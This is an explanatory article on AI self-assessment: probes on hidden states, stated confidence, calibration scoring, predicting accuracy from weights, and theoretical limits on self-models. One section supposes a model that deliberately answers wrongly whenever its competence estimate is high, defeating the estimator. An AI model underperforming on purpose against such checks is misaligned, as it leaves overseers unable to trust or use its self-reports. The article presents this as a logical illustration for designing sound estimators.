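# How an AI model can estimate its own competence with a small self-assessment component

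## What does it mean for a model to estimate its own competence?

An AI model estimates its own competence when it, or a component attached to it, produces a number for how likely the model is to get a task right. People make similar judgments when a student leaves a hard exam question for last or a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to answer whatever they are asked, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) attributes this partly to training and evaluation that reward a model for always producing an answer. With a trustworthy estimate, a system could decline questions it would probably get wrong or pass them to a stronger model or a person.

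To estimate its own competence, a model might have to review everything it has learned. Or it might need only a small trained component that reads some of the model's internal activity while it processes a question. We need a few terms to compare these possibilities, and we can introduce most of them with a single trivia question.

### A trivia question inside a language model

The right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, and the tempting wrong one is Sydney. A language model receives this question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer transforms them using the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next, such as 55% for "Canberra",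 35% for "Sydney" and the rest spread over other tokens (treating each city as one token for simplicity). One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again, so a longer answer takes many forward passes.

For each token of the question, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which typically holds a few thousand numbers in models of this kind. The hidden state at the last token of the question is especially useful because the network has by then processed the whole question but has not yet produced any of the answer. Nobody can tell what the numbers mean by looking at them, but some may be slightly higher on questions that the model goes on to get right.

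The simplest tool for finding such a pattern is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Yax and colleagues write theirs as

estimate = σ(**v** · **t**), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here **t** is the output of the last layer and **v** is the list of weights. If a hidden state had three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, the probe would give the model a 75% chance of success. To find good weights, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions, marks the answers and saves the hidden states. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs are close to 1 where the model was right and close to 0 where it was wrong. In the basic version of the method, the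 model does not change.

A probe of this kind is a minimal self-assessment component, a small trained part that reads a model's internal state and estimates how likely the model is to succeed. The large model whose success it estimates is called the backbone. The probe has a few thousand weights, while the backbone often has billions.

### What the estimate can be about

"Will the model get it right?" can mean several things. Suppose someone asks the model for Australia's capital 100 times. The model samples its tokens at random, so its answers vary, and 55 of them are "Canberra". A pre-answer estimate is made before the model has written anything, and the best one here is 55%. A post-answer estimate concerns one particular answer, partial or finished. Once the model has written "Sydney", the chance that the answer is correct is zero, however good the model is at geography.

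In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish confidence in a single output from the likelihood that the model can solve the problem at all. They argue that earlier work mostly measured the first, while many practical settings require the second. The two estimates also draw on different abilities, because a model can check a finished answer, and checking an answer can be easier than knowing it. Yax and colleagues therefore chose pre-answer estimates, so that confidence would reflect whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can verify one it has already given.

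Competence can also mean accuracy on a whole kind of task. If a model gets 60% of questions about capitals right, that figure helps a buyer choose between models. It doesn't help anyone judge the model's answer about Australia's capital, because the figure is the same for an easy question about France as for a hard one about Burkina Faso.

### Where the estimate comes from

The most obvious way to estimate a model's competence is to ask the model. A prompt can request a percentage, which gives the model's stated confidence. It can also ask a yes/no question such as "Can you answer this question correctly?", in which case the estimate comes from the probabilities of the two replies. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give 0.75. Asking is easy, but a stated percentage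 is generated text and may not match the model's actual accuracy. Yax and colleagues asked ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with about 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the stated percentages and true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Sampling estimates a model's confidence from how consistently it answers. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia twenty times and answers Canberra eighteen times, its confidence is high. This requires generating twenty answers instead of one. A more serious problem is that consistent answers can be wrong, as when a model answers Sydney every time. For multiple-choice questions, Yax and colleagues calculate consistency directly from the probabilities of the options, as 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy, a measure of how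 widely the probability is spread, and M is the number of options. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not that option is correct.

A model's competence can also be estimated from its hidden states, as the probe does. After training, the probe's estimates for the ten models correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics that the training questions had not covered, up from 0.04 for the numbers the models stated before training. The increase overstates what a probe alone can do, because Yax and colleagues also trained extra parameters throughout the network, which could then no longer answer questions. Their result therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself when training alters the network for that purpose. It does not show how much a probe can find in an unaltered, or frozen, backbone.

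### Monitoring and control

An estimate of competence is useful only if something acts on it. The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, built their theory of human memory around this point, and AI researchers have borrowed it widely. They split a thinking system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which has a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. The object level sends information to the meta level, which they call monitoring, and the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing, which they call control.

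In a language model with a self-assessment component, the backbone is the object level and the component monitors it. Control comes from whatever uses the component's estimate, such as a rule that makes the system abstain when the estimate is low or a router that sends the question to another model. Nelson and Narens also sketch a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about the system but no power over it. A probe whose output nobody uses fits this description. Language models without an added component can be in the same position. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), their self-reported confidence correlates with correctness, but they may fail to use such signals when they choose what to do.

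Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested control directly. Each of 17 models could answer a question itself or delegate it to a simulated teammate, to make the team as accurate as possible. Ackerman did not ask for confidence ratings. Delegation tracked the models' own uncertainty and errors, but weakly. After Ackerman accounted for surface signs of difficulty, the correlations were at most 0.3 to 0.5 and varied between question sets.

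"Metacognition", the usual word for this, covers many things in the AI literature, from confidence scores to a model's written reflections on its own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends asking of every finding what the system monitors, how we know this, and whether the result controls anything. Nelson and Narens were similarly cautious about people, treating a person's report about their own memory as a reading from an imperfect instrument, to be compared with the person's performance. It makes sense to treat a chatbot's claim to be 95% sure the same way.

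### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists had been measuring self-assessment for decades before language models existed. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, on the feeling of knowing an answer without being able to recall it. The participants tried to recall answers to general-knowledge questions. For those they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer, then took a multiple-choice test that checked their predictions. Dozens of experiments followed the same pattern. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, summarise the standard finding that such predictions are reliably better than chance but far from perfect. One of their questions was about the capital of Australia, which people can feel sure they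 know because the wrong answer, Sydney, comes to mind.

Hart's participants judged after recall had failed. People also make a judgment before they have retrieved anything, which is closer to a pre-answer estimate. Later researchers call this a feeling of knowing too. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) repeated an experiment on it from *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992). In the 2009 study, 35 participants saw arithmetic problems such as 24 × 36, some of which came back as many as 20 times in the session. Each time, a participant had 850 milliseconds to choose between "retrieve" and "calculate", which forced a decision before the answer itself could come to mind. Those who chose "retrieve" had 2 seconds to type the answer from memory, for 50 points. Those who chose "calculate" had 25 seconds and scrap paper, for 5 points.

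The analysis left out nine people who never retrieved a correct answer in time and seven more because of technical problems. The other 19 chose well between retrieving and calculating. Their average d′, a measure of how well a judgment separates two kinds of case, was 2.17, where 0 is guessing; the 1992 experiment had given 2.04. Leaving out the people who never succeeded inflates the average somewhat. Electrodes on the scalp registered a difference between successful retrievals and calculations from about 200 milliseconds after the problem appeared. The participants also chose "retrieve" liberally. Even in the last quarter of the session, which was their best, only about 45% of those choices led to a correct answer. The scoring probably explains this. Retrieval earned 50 points and calculation 5, so choosing retrieval gives a higher expected score once its chance of success exceeds one in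 ten.

This quick judgment may rest on how familiar the terms of the question are. When Reder and Ritter showed people problems that merely looked like ones they had practised, people felt they knew the answers when they did not. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues instead that the feeling depends on how much partial information, correct or not, comes to mind during the attempt to remember. On either account, people infer what they know from cues that are quick to obtain, rather than inspecting the memory itself. This is encouraging for a small self-assessment component, but it also shows that such a component would go wrong on questions that look familiar and are not.

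People do know some things about their own competence that others can't see. Nelson and Narens report experiments in which each participant took 15 questions they had just failed and ranked them by how likely they were to recognise the answer. An observer who had watched the attempt and a judge who had seen only the questions ranked the same 15 on the participant's behalf. The participants predicted their own results best, followed by the observers and then the judges. In another experiment from the same laboratory, however, statistics on how often people in general recall each answer predicted an individual's results better (rank correlation 0.38) than the individual's own feeling did (0.28). Question difficulty is therefore a strong alternative to self-knowledge as a predictor, and the same applies when the predictions come from a model's hidden states.

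Fu and colleagues apply the term "feeling of knowing" to language models. They use "functional" feeling of knowing to mean a judgment of whether the model can answer, without claiming that the model experiences anything.

### Scoring an estimator

Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions and gets 60 right. Two estimators predict its chance of success on each question. The constant estimator outputs 60% every time. The sorting estimator outputs 90% on 50 of the questions, of which the model gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which the model gets 15 right.

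An estimator is calibrated when its estimates match outcomes, so that 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. Both estimators are perfectly calibrated. The constant one rates every answer 60%, and 60% are right. The sorting one rates 50 answers 90%, of which 45 are right, and another 50 answers 30%, of which 15 are right. Real models are usually miscalibrated. A preregistered study of commercial models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The excess was largest on hard tasks, while on the easiest tasks confidence was lower than accuracy.

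Expected calibration error measures such misses, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Computing it involves grouping the questions by estimate, finding the gap between the average estimate and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Both estimators score 0, the best possible result, so this measure does not distinguish them.

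The Brier score can. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, take the difference between estimate and outcome, square it and average over all questions; lower is better. For the constant estimator:

(60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24.

For the sorting estimator:

(45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability it believes. On a question with a true 30% chance of success, an estimate of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while 10% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score for this reason to rank the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and the most accurate model did not rank as the best calibrated. Comparing scores between models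 of different accuracy requires some care, though, because a model that is right 95% of the time gets a Brier score below 0.05 just by repeating "95%".

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 60 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones, there are 2,400 pairs. The constant estimator ties on every pair, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. The sorting estimator scores the correct answer higher in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and ties in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

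An overconfident version of the sorting estimator divides the questions into the same two groups but outputs 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 30%. Its AUROC is the same because AUROC depends on the order of the estimates, not their exact values.

| Estimator | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Sorting: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
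| Boastful: 99% or 80% | 0.295 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

If its estimates are taken literally, the boastful estimator is worse than the constant one, but it is easy to fix. Anyone with a record of past results can replace 99% with 90% and 80% with 30%, which recovers the sorting estimator. Relabelling can't fix the constant estimator, because it gives every question the same estimate. Nelson and Narens make the same distinction for people, between absolute accuracy (calibration) and relative accuracy (resolution), and cite earlier psychologists who considered resolution more fundamental.

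Fu and colleagues measured the AUROC of yes/no judgments about factual questions in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. It was 0.519 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and 0.819 for the largest they tested, with 32 billion. AUROC did not always increase with size, as the 3-billion model reached 0.739 and the 7-billion model 0.724.

The difference between the constant and the sorting estimator matters when the estimates are used to make decisions. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above two thirds. The constant estimator rates every question at 60%, below that threshold, so the system declines all 100 and scores 0. Answering them all would have lost 20 points. Either way, the system treats every question alike, which requires only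 the model's overall score and no estimator. With the sorting estimator, the system answers the 50 questions rated 90%, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 35 points.

An estimator with perfect foresight would have earned 60 points. Two kinds of error make up the shortfall. Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when the estimator judges that the model can answer but the answer is wrong, and an omission when it judges that the model cannot answer but the answer would have been right. The sorting estimator loses 10 points through 5 illusions and misses out on 15 points through 15 omissions. Lowering the threshold to 25% would remove every omission but raise the number of illusions from 5 to 40.

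## Would a model have to examine all of its parameters to know what it can do?

The sorting estimator made 20 mistakes on 100 questions, and the obvious way to make fewer is to examine more of the model. A language model's parameters, also called weights, hold everything it has learned, so an estimator that examined all of them would seem to miss nothing.

"Full introspection" could mean four things. A program could read every weight and use it in some calculation. Someone could work out from the weights what the model can do, as an engineer works out from a drawing whether a bridge will stand. The model could hold a complete model of itself. Or it could run itself on the task and see how often it succeeds. These require enormously different amounts of work, and one of them is impossible.

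### Reading a trillion weights

*Mistral Large 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Models of this design contain many alternative blocks and send each token through only a few, so each token uses under 5% of the weights. Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 100 billion operations per token in total. The table compares this with other things one could do with a model of that size. It assumes answers of 500 tokens and leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

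| Task | Operations | Equivalent in generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one hidden state | 1.6 × 10⁴ | one six-millionth |
| One token | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Adding up every weight once | 1.05 × 10¹² | 11 |
| One answer | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 500 |
| 25 answers | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12,500 |
| Reading every weight as text | 10²³ | 1.05 trillion |

An ordinary program can read every weight in a model and add them all up, using about as much arithmetic as the model needs to write a short sentence. But the sum doesn't show whether the model knows the capital of Australia.

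A model can't read its own weights, because it takes in text and its weights are not part of that text. If someone wrote them out at one token per weight, they would fill about a million context windows of a million tokens each. Even that is an underestimate, since a number like −0.0137 usually takes several tokens. A context window is the text that a model can take in at once, so the model could see at most about a millionth of its weights at a time. Reading them all would take as much computation as writing two billion answers.

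In another sense, the model uses its weights all the time. The hidden state at the end of the question about Australia already results from applying billions of weights to that question. A linear probe takes this hidden state as its input. If the hidden state holds 8,192 numbers, a plausible length for a large model, the probe has 8,193 parameters, one weight for each number and one constant. The backbone has about 128 million parameters for each parameter in the probe. The probe also adds almost no computation to the forward pass, which has to happen anyway.

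To predict which questions a model will likely get right, an estimator needs the question as well as the model's weights. The weights are the same whether someone asks about France or Burkina Faso, so an estimate computed from them alone is also the same. Even a careful examination of every weight would only produce a constant estimator, though it might be very well calibrated. A forward pass takes less computation than any other known way to find out how a large model's weights respond to a question.

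### Running the model on the task

The most direct way to learn whether a model can do something is to let it try. Suppose its true chance of success on a question is p, and it makes K independent attempts. The share of successes will miss p by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K).

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 attempts has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Halving the error takes 100 attempts. With 25, a measured success rate of 50% could easily come from a model whose true rate is 35% or 65%. That is precise enough to separate hopeless questions from easy ones, but it takes 25 times as much compute as answering once.

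Someone also has to mark the attempts. Anyone who can mark 25 answers to the question about Australia already knows the capital and doesn't need the model. Without marks, repeated attempts show only how consistent the model is. In some fields a computer can mark the attempts, for example by running tests on a program. But a system that has generated and tested 25 programs can just return one that passed.

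Running the model is more useful for measuring its accuracy on a whole kind of task in advance, using questions with known answers. By the same formula, the model's score on 100 randomly chosen questions about capitals estimates its accuracy on capitals to within about 0.05. Developers normally evaluate models this way.

Sampling is a poor way to detect rare events. If a model fails once in a million attempts, even ten thousand attempts will almost certainly show no failure. This is a large part of why some researchers want to work out a network's behaviour from its weights instead.

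### Predicting accuracy from statistics of the weights

Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights works surprisingly well for small image networks. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 networks on each of four collections of pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, and a mixture of animals and vehicles. All the networks had the same four-layer layout, with only 4,970 weights. The researchers randomly varied the training settings, such as the learning rate and the share of the training pictures used.

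For each of a network's four layers, the predictor received the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the main weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. Its input was therefore 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers and no pictures. The predictor was a gradient boosting machine, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each collection, Unterthiner and colleagues trained it on 15,000 networks to predict accuracy from these numbers, then tested it on the rest.

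They scored it with R², which compares its squared errors with those of the best constant prediction. A predictor no better than the constant gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The scores ranged from 0.984 to 0.993.

The predictor was slightly less accurate when it had more inputs. On the animals and vehicles, it reached an R² of 0.970 using all 4,970 raw weights and 0.984 using the 56 statistics. Using only the 170 parameters of the last layer, it reached 0.969, almost the same as with the full set. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the predictor could not compute quartiles from the raw weights and that it learns more easily from fewer inputs. Calculating the statistics still requires reading every weight, but this takes little computation.

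These scores make the task look harder than it was. Many of the networks had failed to train and did no better than chance, and such networks can be easy to spot. Among networks trained on animals and vehicles with two of the optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), the largest bias in the last layer perfectly separated the near-chance group from the others. Predictions made from the seven training settings, without any weights, reached an R² of 0.934 on the same collection. The predictor was probably detecting, in part, how well the training had gone.

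The predictor was also less accurate when Unterthiner and colleagues trained it on one collection of networks and applied it to another. They measured how well it ranked the networks by accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. τ was 0.85 to 0.93 within a collection and 0.60 to 0.80 between collections. The predicted accuracies also drifted away from the true ones, so the predictor kept much of its resolution but lost its calibration. For 216 larger image networks of a different design, a version that used only the last layer's statistics ranked test accuracy with a τ of 0.28 to 0.59, depending on the networks' width.

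This approach does not carry over to a single very large language model for two reasons. The predictor learned from 15,000 trained networks, but a company that trains a trillion-parameter model has only one version of it, or perhaps a handful. The predictor also estimated only one number, accuracy on a fixed collection of pictures. A language model would need a separate predictor for each subject, such as capital cities or tax law, each with its own thousands of examples, and none of them would distinguish an easy question from a hard one. Activity inside the network is a better source for that distinction. Unterthiner and colleagues cite DeChant and colleagues (2019), who could tell from an image network's activations whether it would get a particular picture wrong.

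Unterthiner and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to language models. They cite concurrent work by Martin and Mahoney, in which more complex weight statistics correlated with the quality of leading vision and language models. Such a correlation helps people choose between published models, which is a different problem from knowing when to trust a particular one.

Other researchers have extracted different information from weights, also by learning from large populations of networks. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image networks with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each and found that a short run of consecutive weights reveals a great deal about a network's training setup. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) developed methods that generalise across network sizes and designs, and tested them on ResNet-18, an image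 network with about 11 million parameters, which is about 100,000 times smaller than Mistral Large 4.

### Deducing behaviour without running the network

One can sometimes deduce what a network does on average without running it, just as one can work out the average roll of a die without throwing it. Take a single neuron that receives a random number x from a standard bell curve and outputs 2x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives its exact average output, 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. An estimate made by averaging the neuron's outputs on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.12.

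Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center extended this idea to networks with several layers in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The center wants to detect rare and dangerous behaviour in AI systems before it happens.

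The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn, through to the output. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The step at which each neuron cuts off negative values has no such simple rule, so the method approximates it with polynomials. Tracking more cumulants makes the method more accurate but slower.

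Sampling a network n neurons wide to a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs only about n/ε² when the required error is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and neurons that compute polynomials. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ordinary neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it still often took longer to run, because nobody had tuned it to the hardware.

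The new method did especially well on rare events. Sampling N inputs is nearly useless for estimating a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If this worked on trained models, it could be used to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing.

But all these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and had no competence to estimate. Training creates particular patterns among the neurons, and the method can miss these patterns because it tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve.

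The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly it gets harder to deduce a trained network's accuracy from its weights as the network grows. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and some were trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For a model with 10 parameters, the researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For one with 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%, their deduction was roughly as efficient as sampling. They have not matched sampling's efficiency for one with 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, and would consider doing so a major research breakthrough. Running that model 10,000 times is enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

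Some results cover larger trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk about the group's work, reports that methods with access to a network's internals beat plain sampling for the rare outputs of transformers, the type of network behind language models, with one to four layers. The researchers have since gone back to simpler networks to develop the theory. In 2026, AIcrowd ran a contest with the Center for better ways to estimate a network's activations from its weights. AIcrowd also limited the contest to random networks and called the problem for trained ones "remarkably hard".

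*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's longer-term hope, a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network's structure has an explanation, and that a method using this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The explanation may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. In the most general case, the method would only be guaranteed to match sampling, but the researchers expect to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Even if they are right, the method may be little better than testing for measuring a model's accuracy on common tasks. It would help most with behaviour that tests rarely bring out.

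There may also be networks whose weights nobody can interpret. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code for any reasonable amount of time reveals nothing more than running it would. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that, in the worst case, standard analysis would fail on weights scrambled this way. The group therefore plans to record a network's structure as it forms during training. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles weights like this, but it might, so having all the weights doesn't guarantee being able to find out what they do.

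### Can a system hold a complete model of itself?

Deducing a model's behaviour from its weights is difficult, but no theorem rules it out in ordinary cases. A complete self-model, however, faces a formal limit. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes over time.

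A simple count illustrates the result, though physical systems in general need a more careful argument. A system of ten on/off switches, three of which serve as the observer's memory, has 1,024 possible states. The memory has 8, so the observer can sort the system's states into at most 8 groups. Adding switches to the memory also enlarges the system, so the memory always has fewer states than the system.

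But eight groups may be enough. An observer needs only one switch of memory to record whether a particular switch is on. An estimate of success in whole percentages has 101 possible values, which fit into seven bits. Breuer's theorem rules out a component that tracks everything about the model it belongs to, but it has no bearing on whether a component can sort questions into two groups, or 101, by how likely the model is to answer them correctly.

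*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) comes closer to the design of a self-assessment component. It considers a system with a "meta-level" part that observes, represents or controls the rest, much like the scheme of Nelson and Narens. Its theorem shows that this part cannot completely represent the whole system, even with additional powers of observation, representation or control. The paper concludes that self-representation "can at best be heuristic". A self-assessment component is a heuristic anyway. It needs to be right often enough to be useful, and a developer can measure how often it is right.

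The paper's second conclusion, which matters more in practice, is that systems cannot, in general, empirically test their own self-models. If that is right, a component that outputs 80% has no general way to test from the inside whether 80% is correct. Somebody has to compare its estimates with marked answers, as a researcher does when fitting a probe. The theorem doesn't rule out this comparison, because the researcher and the answer key are outside the system.

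A computer program can contain a full description of itself, though these results might suggest that nothing can. For example, anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". A program that prints its own code, called a quine, works the same way, using a command that fills a template with a copy of the template. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that has its own code and also simulates itself for a limited number of steps.

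This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, because a program's code is a fixed text that the program can copy, whereas the theorem concerns the system's entire present state, including the state of whatever is doing the observing. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a program needs both a working part and a description of that part, so every new function appears twice. If a model of 1.05 trillion parameters carried a literal copy of its weights, it would be about twice the size. It would still have to deduce what those weights can do, or simulate them, which takes at least as long as running the model.

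Zhang and colleagues accept that a description can be useful without copying every weight. They also stress that their construction proves only that such programs can exist. They interpret the experiments as showing that current language models monitor themselves to some extent but don't have complete access to their own workings.

### When the estimate changes the outcome

A model can also make a self-assessment component fail, however much information the component has, by acting against its estimate. Suppose the component estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, and the model receives this estimate before answering. The model can answer correctly, but it gives a wrong answer if the estimate is above 50% and a correct one otherwise. An estimate of 90% therefore guarantees a wrong answer, and an estimate of 30% guarantees a correct one. Logicians call this kind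 of construction a diagonal argument, and many proofs that a problem has no general solution use a variant of it.

Even with access to every weight and to the contrary rule itself, the component could do no better than output exactly 50% each time. That would give it a Brier score of 0.25, which an estimator without any information about the model could also get by always outputting 50%. An infallible self-assessment component is therefore impossible for a system that is able and disposed to act against it. An outsider who reads the estimate, knows the rule and doesn't reveal their prediction to the system can predict the result every time.

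Most ways of reacting to an estimate are less abrupt than the contrary rule. Suppose a model works harder when its estimated chance is low, so that its true chance of success is 0.9 − 0.4e, where e is the estimate it receives. An estimate of 90% would be too high, because the model would relax and succeed only 54% of the time. An estimate of 30% would be too low, because the model would succeed 78% of the time. An estimate of about 64% would match the model's true chance of success. Such a calibrated estimate always exists if the chance of success changes with the estimate without sudden jumps. Under the contrary rule, none exists because the model goes from certain success to certain failure when the estimate reaches 50%.

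A developer can also avoid the problem by sending the estimate only to a router or a rule for abstaining, so that the model can't react to it. The router's decision doesn't make the estimate wrong either, provided the estimate is the probability that the model would succeed if it answered. Developers who want the model to use the estimate, for example to decide how long to work on a problem, should fit the component to results from a model that already sees its estimates, because seeing them can change the model's behaviour.

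## How well do models judge their own competence when asked?

Asking a model how likely it is to be right requires no added component, and it can be done with commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. The replies have ranged from useful to nearly worthless, depending on the model, the wording of the request and what the model's training rewarded.

### Asking whether an answer is true

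*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the best-known early experiments. They used four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any chatbot training.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the model answered with a letter, the largest model's probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size. The results depended heavily on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less calibrated, probably because they could no longer just compare concrete options and had to judge each one on its own.

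Open questions come without options, so Kadavath and colleagues used two steps. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question with the proposed answer, say "Sydney", and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This post-answer estimate comes from the model's token probabilities, so the model never writes a percentage.

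They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programs and passages with a missing last word. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, though, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved AUROC much less, so the examples mainly taught the model what numbers to use rather than how to tell right answers from wrong ones.

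Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, at least on tasks with short answers. If "Canberra" appears three times in the samples and "Sydney" once, the model has some evidence about its own consistency. For models of every size, smaller models' answers were easier to judge than larger models' answers. A model's own mistakes may be especially hard for it to catch, since it produced them because they seemed plausible.

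The same study also tested models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Developers often tune chatbots this way. The tuned models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but one correction largely fixed them on three different tests. It divides the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, converts the results back to probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes 76%. Like the boastful estimator, the tuned models gave numbers that were too high but still carried information.

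### Asking for a percentage

Companies often don't reveal their chatbots' token probabilities, so researchers have to rely on the confidence a chatbot states in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested stated confidence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For comparison, they estimated each model's probability for an answer by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed.

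The stated numbers were usually better calibrated, and their calibration improved further when the model had to give several candidate answers with a probability for each. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error.

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | Trivia | Science exams | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
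| Stated, with four candidates | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues asked the model for several candidate answers, an idea taken from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving a percentage did not help. Letting it express its confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" worked no better overall than asking for numbers.

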